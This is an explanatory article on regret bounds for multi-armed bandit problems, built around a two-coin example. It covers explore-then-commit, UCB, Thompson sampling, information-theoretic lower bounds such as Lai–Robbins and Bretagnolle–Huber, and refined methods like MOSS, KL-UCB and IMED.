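# Regret bounds for Bayesian sequential decision-making

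## What is regret, and what is Bayesian regret?

In sequential decision-making under uncertainty, a learner makes a series of choices, each of which brings a reward and some information about which choices are good. The simplest model is the multi-armed bandit problem. In each of T rounds, where T is called the horizon, the learner takes one of K actions, or arms, and receives a random reward from that action's probability distribution. The distributions stay the same, but the learner does not know their means and sees only the rewards of the actions it takes. Regret is the total reward the learner loses over the T rounds compared with taking the best action every time.

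*Bandit Algorithms*, the standard textbook by Lattimore and Szepesvári, credits the first paper on the bandit problem to the pathologist William R. Thompson in 1933. Thompson objected to medical trials that keep assigning patients blindly while evidence mounts that one treatment works better. The name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied learning in mice and then had people play a machine with two levers, each with its own unknown pay-offs. They called it a "two-armed bandit", after the one-armed bandit of the casino. In 1952 the statistician Herbert Robbins restated the problem formally and introduced regret.

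The difficulty is that in each round the learner must choose between exploiting, which means taking the action that looks best so far, and exploring, which means taking an action that looks worse in case the data so far are misleading. Exploring usually reduces immediate reward, but without it the learner can be left with an inferior action permanently.

Suppose a learner has T = 10,000 tosses to divide between two coins. Coin A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and coin B with probability 0.6; otherwise the reward is 0. The learner does not know which coin is which. Always tossing B gives a total reward of 6,000 on average and always tossing A gives 5,000, so a learner that always tosses A has a regret of 1,000.

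### Regret and its decomposition

Write θ for the world the learner is in, meaning the full set of reward distributions, and π for the learner's policy, the rule that turns past observations into the next action. Let μ(a) be the mean reward of action a, μ_max the largest of these means, and X_t the reward in round t. The regret of π in world θ is

R_T(π, θ) = T · μ_max − E[X_1 + X_2 + … + X_T],

where the expectation E averages over the randomness of the rewards and of the learner's own choices. The world itself stays fixed. This is fixed-world regret, which the literature calls frequentist regret.

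An equivalent form is easier to work with, and nearly every proof about bandits starts from it. Define the gap of an action as Δ(a) = μ_max − μ(a), the average loss from taking a once instead of the best action. In round t the learner takes some action A_t, and the reward it then expects is μ(A_t), so its expected loss in that round is E[Δ(A_t)]. Summing over rounds gives the regret:

R_T = E[Δ(A_1) + Δ(A_2) + … + Δ(A_T)].

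Now group the rounds by the action taken in them. If N_T(a) is the number of rounds in which the learner took action a, then a contributes Δ(a) exactly N_T(a) times, and therefore

R_T = Σ_a Δ(a) · E[N_T(a)].

Regret is the sum over actions of each action's gap times the expected number of times the learner takes it. The best action has a gap of zero, so it contributes nothing. In the two-coin world, only coin A has a positive gap, 0.1, so the regret is 0.1 times the expected number of tosses of A. A learner keeps regret low by rarely taking bad actions, especially those with large gaps.

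This formula leaves out the luck of individual tosses. A learner that always tosses B has zero regret, whether it earns 5,900 or 6,100.

### Trying first and then committing

The most direct way to handle the conflict is to separate the two activities in time. A learner that follows explore-then-commit tosses each coin m times, compares the two averages, and tosses the coin with the higher average for all the remaining rounds. By the decomposition, its regret has two parts. The trial uses m tosses of coin A and costs 0.1m. If the learner then commits to A by mistake, it loses a further 0.1 in each of the remaining 10,000 − 2m rounds. So

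R_T = 0.1m + 0.1 · (10,000 − 2m) · P(A's average comes out higher).

The normal approximation gives the probability. A single toss of a coin near 0.5 has variance of about 1/4, so the difference between two averages of m tosses has variance of about 1/(2m). For m = 100, its standard deviation is 0.071. The true difference of 0.1 is 1.41 standard deviations from zero, so the observed difference has the wrong sign with probability 0.079. The regret is then 10 + 980 × 0.079, or about 87. The table shows the same calculation for longer trials.

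| Tosses of each coin (m) | Chance of committing to A | Cost of the trial | Expected cost after committing | Regret | Guaranteed upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.9% | 10 | 77 | 87 | 371 |
| 300 | 0.72% | 30 | 7 | 37 | 77 |
| 500 | 0.08% | 50 | 1 | 51 | 56 |

A trial of 100 tosses is too short and one of 500 is too long, while 300 is close to the best choice. The last column comes from a theorem that Lattimore and Szepesvári prove without the normal approximation. The theorem shows that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the chance of committing to the wrong action is at most exp(−mΔ²), where Δ is the gap between the two actions. Such an upper bound is guaranteed to hold, but it can be far above the true regret, as it is at m = 100.

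The average of 87 also combines two very different outcomes. With m = 100, the learner loses 10 in about 92% of runs and 990 in the other 8%. Because regret is an expectation, two methods with the same regret can carry very different risks of a disastrous run.

Another weakness of explore-then-commit is that the right m depends on the horizon and on the gap, which the learner does not know. If the learner keeps m = 300 but plays a million rounds, the 0.72% chance of committing to the worse coin adds about 715 to the expected regret, on top of the 30 from the trial. One remedy is for the learner to alternate between the coins until their averages are clearly apart, instead of fixing m in advance.

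### Why a purely greedy learner can fail

Suppose the learner drops the trial. It tosses each coin once and from then on always tosses the coin with the higher average, updating the averages as it goes. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the first toss of A pays and the first toss of B does not. B's average is then 0, while A's average always stays above 0 because A has paid once. The learner therefore never tosses B again and never corrects its estimate of B.

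In those runs the learner tosses A in all but one round. The regret is then at least 0.2 × 0.1 × (T − 1), or about 200 for 10,000 rounds. This regret is linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to the horizon and the average loss per round never shrinks. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), which tests language models on bandit problems, calls runs that abandon the best arm for good "suffix failures" and attributes the greedy learner's suffix failures to its complete lack of exploration. A longer opening trial makes this failure less likely, but for any fixed length its probability stays above zero, so the regret stays linear.

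Exploring at a constant rate also leads to linear regret. A learner that takes a random coin in 10% of rounds and the better-looking coin otherwise will eventually identify B, but it will keep tossing A in about 5% of rounds. This adds 0.005 to its regret per round, or 50 over 10,000 rounds. Brunskill (2026) warns in *Lecture 13* of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning that greedy choice can produce linear regret with or without such random exploration, and that pessimism about untested actions can too. For regret to grow more slowly than linearly, a learner has to keep exploring, but less and less often.

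### Bayesian, minimax and simple regret

A policy has a separate fixed-world regret for each world, and a policy that does well in one world may do badly in another. A learner who always tosses the first coin has zero regret if that coin is B and 1,000 if it is A. Comparing policies therefore requires some way to combine their regrets across worlds.

One way is to average. A prior is a probability distribution Q over worlds that expresses the learner's beliefs before it sees any data. The Bayesian regret of π is its fixed-world regret averaged over the prior:

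BR_T(π, Q) = Σ_θ Q(θ) · R_T(π, θ),

with an integral in place of the sum when the worlds form a continuum. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to "the first coin is B" and "the second coin is B". Explore-then-commit with m = 300 treats the coins alike, so its regret is 37 in both worlds and its Bayesian regret is 37. The learner who always tosses the first coin has a Bayesian regret of 500. Now suppose the prior puts 99% on the first coin being B. Explore-then-commit stays at 37, while always tossing the first coin drops to 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Under that prior the stubborn learner is the better one, although it still loses 1,000 if the unlikely world turns out to be the real one.

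Bayesian regret can therefore be small even if the regret is large in worlds with low prior probability. But if the Bayesian regret is B, the worlds where the regret is 10B or more have a total prior probability of at most 1/10. Averaging is easiest to justify when the prior describes how often each world occurs. It also has a practical advantage. Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that once the prior and horizon are fixed, finding the best policy is an ordinary optimisation problem. The solution is the Bayes-optimal policy, though it usually takes too much computation to find.

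The cautious alternative is to judge a policy by its worst world. The minimax regret of a class of worlds is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can guarantee over that class:

minimax regret = min over π of ( max over θ of R_T(π, θ) ).

A policy's worst-case regret depends on which worlds are possible. If the only possible worlds are the two orderings of A and B, explore-then-commit with m = 300 has a worst-case regret of 37, so the minimax regret is at most 37. If the coins may have any probabilities, the same rule has a regret of about 75 when two coins near 0.5 differ by 0.035, and 300 when one coin has probability 1 and the other 0. Bayesian regret is an average over the worlds in the prior, so it is never larger than the policy's worst-case regret over those worlds. An upper bound on worst-case regret is therefore also an upper bound on Bayesian regret, but the reverse does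 not hold. Neither quantity can generally be zero, because lower bounds show that every learner has some regret in some world.

Sometimes the rewards along the way do not matter and only the final choice does, as when a researcher tests drug candidates in order to send one to human trials. Simple regret is the expected shortfall of the action that the learner recommends at the end. If Â is that action,

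simple regret = μ_max − E[μ(Â)].

After 300 tosses of each coin, the recommendation is wrong with probability 0.0072, so the simple regret is 0.1 × 0.0072, or about 0.0007. Lowering simple regret can raise regret. Splitting all 10,000 tosses evenly reduces the chance of a wrong recommendation to about one in 10²³, but it gives a regret of 500. A learner that plays T rounds and then recommends an action picked at random from its past choices has a simple regret of R_T / T. Every policy with low regret therefore yields a decent recommendation, although uniform testing eventually gives a far better one if the world stays fixed as the number of rounds grows.

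### Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

Two families of methods explore without a separate trial or knowledge of the gap. Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods use the principle of optimism, treating each action as if its mean were as high as the data plausibly allow. For rewards between 0 and 1, one version works as follows.

1. Take every action once.
2. For each action, compute its average reward so far and add a bonus of √(log T / n), where n is the number of times the learner has taken that action. (Logarithms here are natural.)
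3. Take the action with the highest total, record the reward, and return to step 2.

The bonus makes the total an upper bound on the true mean with high probability. With T = 10,000, suppose A has paid 50 times in 100 tosses and B has paid 240 times in 400. A's bound is 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80 and B's is 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75. The learner tosses A, although A has the lower average, because A has been tossed less and so has a larger bonus. Each further toss shrinks A's bonus. If both averages settled at their true values, the two bounds would balance at the end of the 10,000 rounds with about 535 tosses of A, for a regret of about 54. That is more than the 37 of a well-tuned explore-then-commit rule, but UCB doesn't need the gap of 0.1 as an input. Optimism also prevents the greedy learner's mistake of abandoning a coin after one unlucky toss, because a coin tossed only once has a large bonus and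 is soon tossed again.

Thompson sampling, which Thompson proposed in 1933, replaces the bonus with random draws. The learner starts with a prior distribution over possible worlds and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior as data arrive. In each round, it draws one world from the posterior, takes the action that is best in that world, and updates the posterior with the observed reward.

For coins, the usual prior for an unknown probability is a Beta distribution, Beta(α, β), which has mean α/(α + β). Beta(1, 1) treats all probabilities between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A toss that pays raises α by one, and a toss that does not pay raises β by one. If the learner starts from Beta(1, 1) for both coins, and after ten tosses each A has paid five times and B six times, the posteriors are Beta(6, 6) for A, with mean 0.50, and Beta(7, 5) for B, with mean 0.583. The learner draws one number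 from each posterior and tosses the coin with the larger number, so it tosses A with probability 0.335. If it tosses B and B fails to pay, B's posterior becomes Beta(7, 6), with mean 0.538, and the learner uses that posterior in the next round.

The figure of 0.335 is also the posterior probability that A is the better coin. In general, Thompson sampling takes each action with exactly the posterior probability that it is best. Lattimore and Szepesvári call this observation the key insight of their proof about the method's Bayesian regret. It also explains why exploration decreases on its own. After 50 pay-offs in 100 tosses of A and 240 in 400 of B, the data that made the UCB learner toss A with certainty, Thompson sampling tosses A with a probability of only about 3.5%. Unlike the Bayes-optimal policy, Thompson sampling does not take into account how useful the information from a toss would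 be in the remaining rounds.

### Rates of growth and measures of information

Results about regret usually describe how it grows with T and K and leave out constant factors. R_T = O(√T) means that R_T is at most some constant times √T, Ω(√T) means it is at least some constant times √T, and Θ(√T) means both hold. Õ(√T) is like O(√T) but also ignores logarithmic factors such as log T. Regret is sublinear when R_T / T tends to zero.

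The differences between rates grow with the horizon. At T = 10,000, log T is 9.2, √T is 100 and T^(2/3) is 464. At T = 1,000,000, they are 13.8, 1,000 and 10,000. Explore-then-commit has O(√T) regret for gaps up to 1 when its trial length depends on both the true gap and the horizon, but its best guarantee is O(T^(2/3)) when the trial length depends only on the horizon.

Other results rest on how fast observations can separate one world from another. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures this for two distributions P and Q:

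D(P, Q) = Σ_x P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P, Q) is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. If the data come from P, each observation raises the log-odds of P against Q by D(P, Q) on average. For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 against one that lands heads with probability 0.6, the divergence is 0.020 nats per toss. Divergences of independent tosses add up, so 300 tosses provide about 6 nats. For two normal distributions with the same variance σ² and means a distance Δ apart, the divergence is Δ²/(2σ²), so halving the gap quadruples the number of observations needed to detect it.

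Entropy measures uncertainty within a single distribution:

H(P) = Σ_x P(x) · log( 1 / P(x) ).

A learner who thinks the two coins are equally likely to be the better one has an entropy of log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats about which is better. The entropy falls to 0.325 nats when the learner is 90% confident in one coin, and to zero when the learner is certain.

Mutual information is the expected drop in entropy about one quantity from observing another. With A_best for the identity of the best action and X for a reward,

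I(A_best; X) = H(A_best) − E[ H(A_best | X) ].

Suppose the learner knows that one coin pays with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.6, thinks each is equally likely to be the better coin, and tosses the first coin once. If it pays, the probability that it is the better coin rises from 0.5 to 0.545. If it does not, the probability falls to 0.444. The expected entropy of the better coin's identity after the toss is 0.688 nats, a reduction of 0.005 nats, which is less than a hundredth of the initial entropy. This reduction equals the average KL divergence between the reward's distribution once the better coin is known and its distribution beforehand.

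## Why can no learner avoid regret altogether?

A learner can base its choices only on the rewards it has seen. If two worlds produce nearly the same rewards but have different best actions, the learner behaves nearly the same way in both, so in at least one of them it earns less than the best action would. Most proofs of lower bounds on regret make this argument quantitative.

### Two worlds that the data barely separate

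Suppose action 1 always gives a reward of 0, and the learner knows this. Action 2 gives a normally distributed reward with variance 1, whose mean is Δ in the good world and −Δ in the bad world. The learner knows Δ but not which world it is in. It incurs regret Δ each time it takes action 1 in the good world or action 2 in the bad world.

Suppose T = 10,000 and Δ = 0.005. Even if the learner takes action 2 in every round, its average reward has a standard error of 0.01, which is also the gap between the two possible means. The data from all 10,000 rounds therefore separate the two worlds by only one standard error, and the learner has to make most of its choices with less data.

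The proof for a general policy has four steps.

1. Let M be the event that the learner takes action 2 in more than half of the rounds. In the bad world, M costs at least ΔT/2. In the good world, the opposite of M costs at least ΔT/2, because the learner then takes action 1 in at least half of the rounds. So R_bad ≥ (ΔT/2) · P_bad(M) and R_good ≥ (ΔT/2) · P_good(not M).

2. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber proved in the late 1970s, limits how small both probabilities can be at once. For any two distributions P and Q and any event M,

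   P(M) + Q(not M) ≥ ½ · exp(−D(P, Q)).

3. Here P and Q are the distributions of the learner's whole record of T rounds in the bad and the good world. Divergences add up over rounds, and a round with action 1 contributes nothing, because action 1 pays 0 in both worlds. A round with action 2 contributes (2Δ)²/2 = 2Δ², since the two means are 2Δ apart. The divergence is therefore 2Δ² · E_bad[N_T(2)], which is at most 2Δ²T.

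4. Adding the two regrets gives R_bad + R_good ≥ (ΔT/4) · exp(−2Δ²T). The worse of the two is at least half of the sum:

   max(R_bad, R_good) ≥ (ΔT/8) · exp(−2Δ²T).

The inequality holds for every Δ, so the last step is to pick the Δ that gives the largest lower bound. The bound is small when the gap is large, because the learner soon detects its mistakes, and also when the gap is tiny, because mistakes add little regret even though the learner can't detect them. At T = 10,000, Δ = 0.05 gives a bound of practically zero and Δ = 0.001 gives 1.2. The best choice is Δ = 1/(2√T), which makes the exponent −1/2. The worse regret is then at least √T/16 · exp(−1/2), or about 0.038√T, which is 3.8 at T = 10,000.

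A learner that picks actions at random has a regret of 25 in both of these worlds, so 3.8 is a cautious figure. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, apply the inequality to each round separately instead of to the event M. This doubles the constant for these two worlds, to about 7.6 at T = 10,000, and leaves the order √T unchanged. Randomizing does not help the learner, because its random draws have the same distribution in both worlds and add nothing to the divergence. Since the proof bounds the average of the two regrets, the same figure is also a lower bound on the Bayesian regret under a prior that gives the two worlds equal weight.

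The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality has a short proof, which Bubeck and colleagues give in an appendix. Suppose a given record has probability p under P and q under Q. Each record adds either p or q to P(M) + Q(not M), so the total is at least Σ min(p, q). The product of min(p, q) and max(p, q) is pq, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (Σ √(pq))² ≤ Σ min(p, q) · Σ max(p, q). The last sum is at most 2, so Σ min(p, q) ≥ ½ (Σ √(pq))². Σ √(pq) is the average of √(q/p) under P, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so Σ √(pq) ≥ exp(−D(P, Q)/2). Squaring this gives P(M) + Q(not M) ≥ ½ exp(−D(P, Q)).

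Kulkarni and Lugosi (1997) use almost the same pair of worlds in *Minimax Lower Bounds for the Two-Armed Bandit Problem* to show that for every horizon and every policy there is a gap at which the learner does hardly better than random guessing. This sounds more drastic than regret of order √T, but the two results are compatible because the gap shrinks as the horizon grows. The learner may take the wrong action almost half the time, but each mistake then adds very little regret.

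### More actions

When a learner divides T rounds among K actions, it takes some action at most T/K times on average. The proof compares problems that differ in the rewards of that action. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) gives a compact version of the proof.

Every policy has zero regret in a world of K fair coins. Let k be the coin that the learner tosses least often on average in that world, and consider a second world in which coin k gives a reward with probability 1/2 + ε and the others stay fair. The divergence between a fair coin and coin k is about 2ε² nats per toss. The learner tosses k at most T/K times on average in the first world, so the total divergence is at most about 2ε²T/K nats, which is 1/8 of a nat for ε = ¼√(K/T). By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of D can change the expected value of a quantity between 0 and 1 by at most √(D/2), which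 here is 1/4. The learner therefore tosses k in at most about 1/K + 1/4 of the rounds on average in the second world, where k is the best coin. It loses ε per round in the remaining rounds, which make up at least about a quarter of the total.

The regret is then roughly T · ε/4 = √(KT)/16 or more. With the approximations made exact, Garivier and colleagues get

worst-case regret ≥ (1/20) · min(√(KT), T),

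and they note that the constant can rise to 1/8. With the constant of 1/20 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 16 for ten actions and 50 for a hundred. The argument does not depend on which coin the learner neglects. Whichever it is, there is a world in which that coin is the best one.

Lattimore and Szepesvári use the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality to prove a similar bound for normal rewards, (1/27)√((K−1)T). The notes *13 Lower Bounds* (2026) on their textbook list the steps. In the first world, one action has mean Δ and the rest have mean 0. The second world is the same except that the least-tried of the rest has mean 2Δ. For two actions the bound is 0.037√T, nearly the same as in the two-world proof above.

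These lower bounds are close to what learners can achieve. In *Information-theoretic lower bounds*, Koehler (2026) compares the √(KT) limit with the guarantee of order √(KT log T) for a standard upper confidence bound method. The two differ by a constant factor and a factor of √(log T), which is only about 3 at T = 10,000.

### The Lai–Robbins bound for one fixed world

The √(KT) bound relies on a hard world whose gap shrinks as the horizon grows. In a fixed world, regret can grow much more slowly, and *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) shows how slowly.

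Their theorem covers worlds whose reward distributions all come from one known family, such as coins with any probability strictly between 0 and 1. It applies to a learner that does well in every such world, in the sense that its regret in each grows more slowly than any power of T: more slowly than T^0.5, than T^0.01, and so on. For such a learner, in every fixed world where the means are not all equal,

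lim inf (as T → ∞) of R_T / log T ≥ Σ_a Δ(a) / D(P_a, P_best),

where the sum runs over the inferior actions, P_a is the reward distribution of action a, and P_best is that of the best action. Lai and Robbins also constructed methods that attain this limit.

For coins A and B, whose divergence is 0.0204 nats per toss, the sum is 0.1/0.0204 ≈ 4.9. Multiplying it by log 10,000 ≈ 9.2 gives a regret of about 45. The learner has to toss the worse coin, A, about 9.2/0.0204 ≈ 450 times, and each of these tosses adds 0.1 to the regret.

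The proof again uses two worlds, but the learner must now do well in both. In the real world, A pays with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.6. In the alternative world, B is unchanged and A pays with probability 0.61, making A the better coin. Only tosses of A can help the learner tell these worlds apart. A good learner tosses A rarely in the real world and almost always in the alternative one, so it needs enough information from tosses of A to distinguish them.

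The learner needs about log T nats of evidence against the alternative world before it can give up on A. Suppose it gave up at half of log T nats, which means odds of √T to 1. If the alternative world were the real one, evidence this misleading would still appear with probability around 1/√T. The learner would then lose 0.01 in nearly all of the T rounds, and this risk adds a term of order √T to its regret, which the condition forbids. The same calculation rules out any threshold of c log T nats with c fixed below 1. Each toss of A provides only about 0.0204 nats.

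Garivier and colleagues turn this into a proof of a few lines. Let f be the expected share of rounds in which the learner tosses A in the real world, and f′ the same share in the alternative world. Their central inequality is

E[N_T(A)] · D(A, A′) ≥ kl(f, f′),

where A′ is coin A as it is in the alternative world, and kl(f, f′) is the divergence between two coins that pay with probabilities f and f′. It holds because no summary of the record can separate the two worlds better than the full record does. For a learner that meets the condition, f tends to 0 and 1 − f′ is eventually below T^c/T for every c > 0. The right-hand side is then at least about (1 − c) · log T. Dividing by D(A, A′), letting c go to zero and moving A′ down towards 0.6 gives the theorem.

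Lai and Robbins's original proof compares the probabilities of individual records in the two worlds, and it establishes slightly more than a bound on the average. For any small ε, the probability that the learner takes an inferior action fewer than (1 − ε) · log T/D times tends to zero. Almost every run therefore incurs this regret, not just a few unlucky ones that raise the average.

The theorem would be false without the condition, because a learner that always tosses the first coin has zero regret when that coin is B. The condition excludes this learner because its regret is linear when B is the second coin.

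### Why a regret of 37 does not contradict a bound of 45

Explore-then-commit with 300 tosses of each coin has a regret of 37 at T = 10,000. Two features of the theorem explain why this is less than 45.

The bound is asymptotic, so it applies to the limit of R_T / log T as T grows and does not give a minimum regret for any particular horizon. For example, for two coins with reward probabilities 0.50 and 0.51, the formula gives about 460 at T = 10,000, but a learner that tosses the worse coin in every round has an expected regret of only 100.

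The 300-toss rule also fails the condition. The number 300 suits one gap and one horizon, and if the learner keeps that number fixed, its regret grows linearly with the horizon. The table shows how the rule performs over longer horizons, calculated with the normal approximation. The last column gives the regret of the best trial length for these two coins, chosen with knowledge of both the gap and the horizon.

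| Horizon | Lai–Robbins formula | 300 tosses of each coin | Best trial length for these coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 45 | 37 | 36 |
| 100,000 | 56 | 101 | 58 |
| 1,000,000 | 68 | 745 | 79 |

Over a million rounds, even the ideal trial, which tosses each coin about 700 times, loses more than the formula gives. A learner that does not know the gap loses even more.

### What holds at finite horizons

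The Lai–Robbins formula can mislead at realistic horizons, even for methods that meet its condition. Garivier and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling on six coins with probabilities between 0.005 and 0.05, averaging over 500 runs. The regret grew almost linearly at first and stayed below the asymptotic lower bound at every horizon they plotted.

"Explore First, Exploit Next: The True Shape of Regret in Bandit Problems" describes three phases of regret. At first the learner can't tell the actions apart, so it takes them all about equally often and regret grows almost linearly. A transition follows as differences emerge. In the last phase the learner is only confirming what it already believes, and regret grows logarithmically. In applications with many actions, the learner may never reach this phase.

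For the early phase they prove bounds that hold in every world, under mild assumptions about the learner. One assumption is that the learner always takes the best action at least as often as random choice would. Then it takes an inferior action a, on average, at least

(T/K) · (1 − √(2T · D(P_a, P_best)))

times, if the rewards come from coins. As long as T is at most 1/(8D), this is at least half of what random choice would give. For coins of 0.50 and 0.49, that phase lasts 625 rounds, and the worse coin gets at least a quarter of the tosses in it. For coins of 0.5 and 0.6 it lasts only six. In simulations the linear phase seemed to last longer than the theorem guarantees.

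This bound does not account for the extra time needed to sort out more actions. Another theorem does, for learners that treat identical actions alike and do no worse when the inferior actions get worse. With seven coins spread between 0.043 and 0.05, the theorem covers about the first 1,600 rounds and guarantees that at least 41% of them go to inferior coins.

Garivier and colleagues show that, for large T, the expected number of times a good learner takes an inferior action is at least (log T)/D minus a correction of order log log T. A correction of this order cannot be avoided, because Honda and Takemura had already found a method whose upper bound contains a negative term of the same order. This is one reason regret can stay below the log T formula for so long. The theorem is less useful for calculating a bound on a given problem. For the two coins, the correction terms in the proof outweigh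 the main term until T passes about 10^13.

The two-world argument gives a more reliable bound at moderate horizons, because it places no condition on the learner and doesn't require T to go to infinity. Garivier and colleagues sharpen it for the worlds with means 0 and ±Δ. They show that the regret in the worse world is at least the smaller of TΔ/2 and W(TΔ²/1.2)/(2Δ), where W(u) is the solution w of w · exp(w) = u. For Δ = 0.1, this is 16 at T = 10,000 and 35 at T = 1,000,000. The same argument applies to two coins, one that gives a reward with probability 0.6 and another that does so with probability 0.5 in one world and 0.7 in the other. At T = 10,000, every learner has a regret of at least 5 in one of these worlds. This is far below 37 and 45, but unlike the Lai–Robbins formula, it is a proven lower bound at that horizon.

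### When regret stays zero or bounded

The two-world argument assumes that a different action is best in some possible world, and that the rewards of the action the learner favours do not reveal which world is real. If either assumption fails, regret need not grow with T.

If the prior already settles which action is best, there is no alternative world in which another action is better. For example, if B is the best coin in every world with positive prior probability, the learner tosses B from the start and has zero regret in all of them, however uncertain it is about the exact probabilities. A prior that puts 99% probability on B being best is not enough, because the other 1% includes a world in which a learner that always tossed B would be wrong in every round.

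Even without such a prior, there may be no alternative in which another coin is better. If one coin gives a reward on every toss, no other coin can be better, and the Lai–Robbins sum is zero because the divergence in its denominator is infinite. A learner can stay with each coin until it fails to give a reward, and switch to a UCB method only after every coin has failed. With two coins, one that always gives a reward and one that does so half the time, this policy tosses the worse coin at most twice on average if it starts with that coin, and never if it starts with the better one, whatever the horizon.

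The other premise no longer holds if the learner knows the best mean and the gap. Bubeck and colleagues study a simple policy for a learner that knows one action has mean 0 and the other −Δ, but not which is which.

1. Take each action once.
2. If at least one action's average is above −Δ/2, take the action with the highest average.
3. Otherwise take both actions once and return to step 2.

With noise of variance 1, the regret is at most Δ + 16/Δ at every horizon. After n tries, an inferior action's average is above the threshold with probability at most exp(−nΔ²/8), and these probabilities add up to at most 8/Δ² over all n. The same bounds hold for the best action's average falling below the threshold. The learner therefore takes the inferior action at most 1 + 16/Δ² times on average, and each time adds Δ to the regret.

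Unlike in the two-world proof, the means of both actions now differ between the worlds. If action 1 has mean 0 in one world, it has mean −Δ in the other. The learner therefore gathers evidence about which world it is in from every action, including the one it thinks best, and its chance of a mistake shrinks exponentially without deliberate exploration. For the coins of 0.5 and 0.6 in an unknown order, the rewards vary less, and the same proof bounds the regret at about 40 at any horizon. This is below the Lai–Robbins figure of 45 at 10,000 rounds and well below the figure of 68 at a million. The policy would do badly with other coins, so the condition of the Lai–Robbins theorem excludes it. Bubeck and colleagues show that over long horizons, no learner can push regret below about 1/(4Δ) in both worlds, so some regret still remains.

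Knowing the gap alone does not help in the same way. If action 1 has mean reward 0 and action 2 has mean reward either Δ or −Δ, the learner knows the gap, but the larger of its regrets in these two worlds still grows like log T. Action 1 has mean reward 0 in both worlds, so a learner that settles on it gets no more information about which world it is in.

A learner that knows only the best mean can keep its regret bounded at any horizon. Bubeck and colleagues first published a theorem saying that this was impossible, but later withdrew the proof. Garivier and colleagues give a method that achieves it. In each round, the method picks at random among the actions whose averages are not significantly below the known best mean, and if there are none, it takes every action once. This works because the learner can compare each action's rewards with the known mean instead of with the rewards of other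 actions. The regret is at most the sum of 36 · log(17/Δ)/Δ + 3Δ over the inferior actions, where Δ is each action's gap. For one inferior action with a gap of 0.1, the bound is about 1,850. This is worse than the trivial limit of 1,000 at T = 10,000, and becomes useful only at horizons beyond 18,500.

Fuller feedback has a similar effect. If the learner sees every action's reward in each round, it can keep its regret to order 1/Δ by choosing the action with the highest average reward so far, as Bubeck and colleagues point out for two actions. It needs no prior knowledge of the means, because favouring one action no longer cuts off information about the others.

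## What does "optimal up to a constant factor" mean?

A method is optimal up to a constant factor, or rate-optimal, if there is a fixed number C such that its worst-case regret is at most C times the minimax regret at every horizon T. C can be arbitrarily large and may depend on anything that does not change with T, including the number of actions K. Researchers use "optimal" for four standards: the right growth in T, the right growth in both T and either K or the problem's dimension, the exact Lai–Robbins constant in every fixed world, and the highest possible expected reward under a prior.

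### The right growth in T

Mirror descent meets the weakest of these standards. *Two-Armed Bandit Problem, Data Processing, and Parallel Version of the Mirror Descent* (Kolnogorov, Nazin and Shiyan, 2017) analyses a version for two coins. The learner keeps a penalty score for each action, starting from zero, and repeats two steps.

1. Draw an action at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−score/β), where β grows like √t over the rounds t.
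2. If the action fails to pay, add 1/p to its score, where p is the probability with which the learner drew it.

Dividing by p corrects for a rarely drawn action having few chances to collect penalties, so each score grows on average at the rate the action fails. For two coins, the regret is at most about 2.36√(T+1), or 236 at T = 10,000. For K actions, the regret guarantee for this kind of method is of order √(KT log K), which is optimal in T but larger than optimal in K by a factor of √(log K).

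Sometimes the constant hides much more than this. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, study games in which the learner sees a signal instead of its own loss. For the games with minimax regret of order √T, all earlier upper bounds contained a constant that could be arbitrarily large, even when the numbers of actions and outcomes were fixed. For a large subclass of these games, they prove a bound without this constant: K^(3/2) · (d+1) · √(8T log K) for K actions and d outcomes. With three actions and three outcomes, the bound is about 6,200 at T = 10,000.

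### The right growth in K

Audibert and Bubeck introduced MOSS in 2009 to remove the extra logarithm. It is a UCB method for rewards between 0 and 1 whose bonus is √(log(T/(Kn))/n) after n tries of an action, and zero once n exceeds T/K. With two coins and T = 10,000, the bonus after 100 tosses is 0.20, compared with 0.30 for the UCB rule described earlier. The learner can tolerate a higher probability of misjudging an action it has tried many times because it can only misjudge that action slightly.

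The textbook by Lattimore and Szepesvári shows that regret is at most 39√(KT), plus the sum of the gaps, for a version of MOSS with a bonus twice as wide to allow for noise of variance 1. This matches the minimax rate in both T and K. But the book's lower bound for the same kind of rewards is (1/27)√((K−1)T), so the two bounds differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

MOSS can also try the worse option more often than necessary in a fixed world. Over long horizons, its bonus falls below the gap Δ only after about (log T)/Δ² tries. For the coins of 0.5 and 0.6, that is 100 log T tosses of the worse coin, roughly twice the 49 log T that the Lai–Robbins theorem requires. The original version of MOSS must also be given the horizon in advance.

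### The exact Lai–Robbins constant

KL-UCB closes that gap by replacing the bonus with a bound based on the KL divergence. The upper bound for an action is the largest mean q for which n · D(average, q) is at most about log T. In the earlier example, with 50 pay-offs in 100 tosses of A and 240 in 400 of B, KL-UCB gives upper bounds of 0.705 and 0.701 instead of 0.80 and 0.75, so the learner only just prefers A. If A's average stays at 0.5, its bound falls to 0.6 after (log T)/D(0.5, 0.6) tosses, the number in the Lai–Robbins theorem, which is about 450 at T = 10,000. For coins and many other families of rewards, KL-UCB attains the theorem's exact constant in the limit of large T.

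IMED, which Honda and Takemura introduced in 2015, also attains it and doesn't need to know the horizon. In each round the learner computes n · D(average, best average) + log n for every action and takes the action with the smallest value. With the same data, A's value is 2.04 + 4.61 = 6.65 and B's is log 400 = 5.99, so the learner tosses B. If the averages don't change, it returns to A once B has had about 770 tosses in total.

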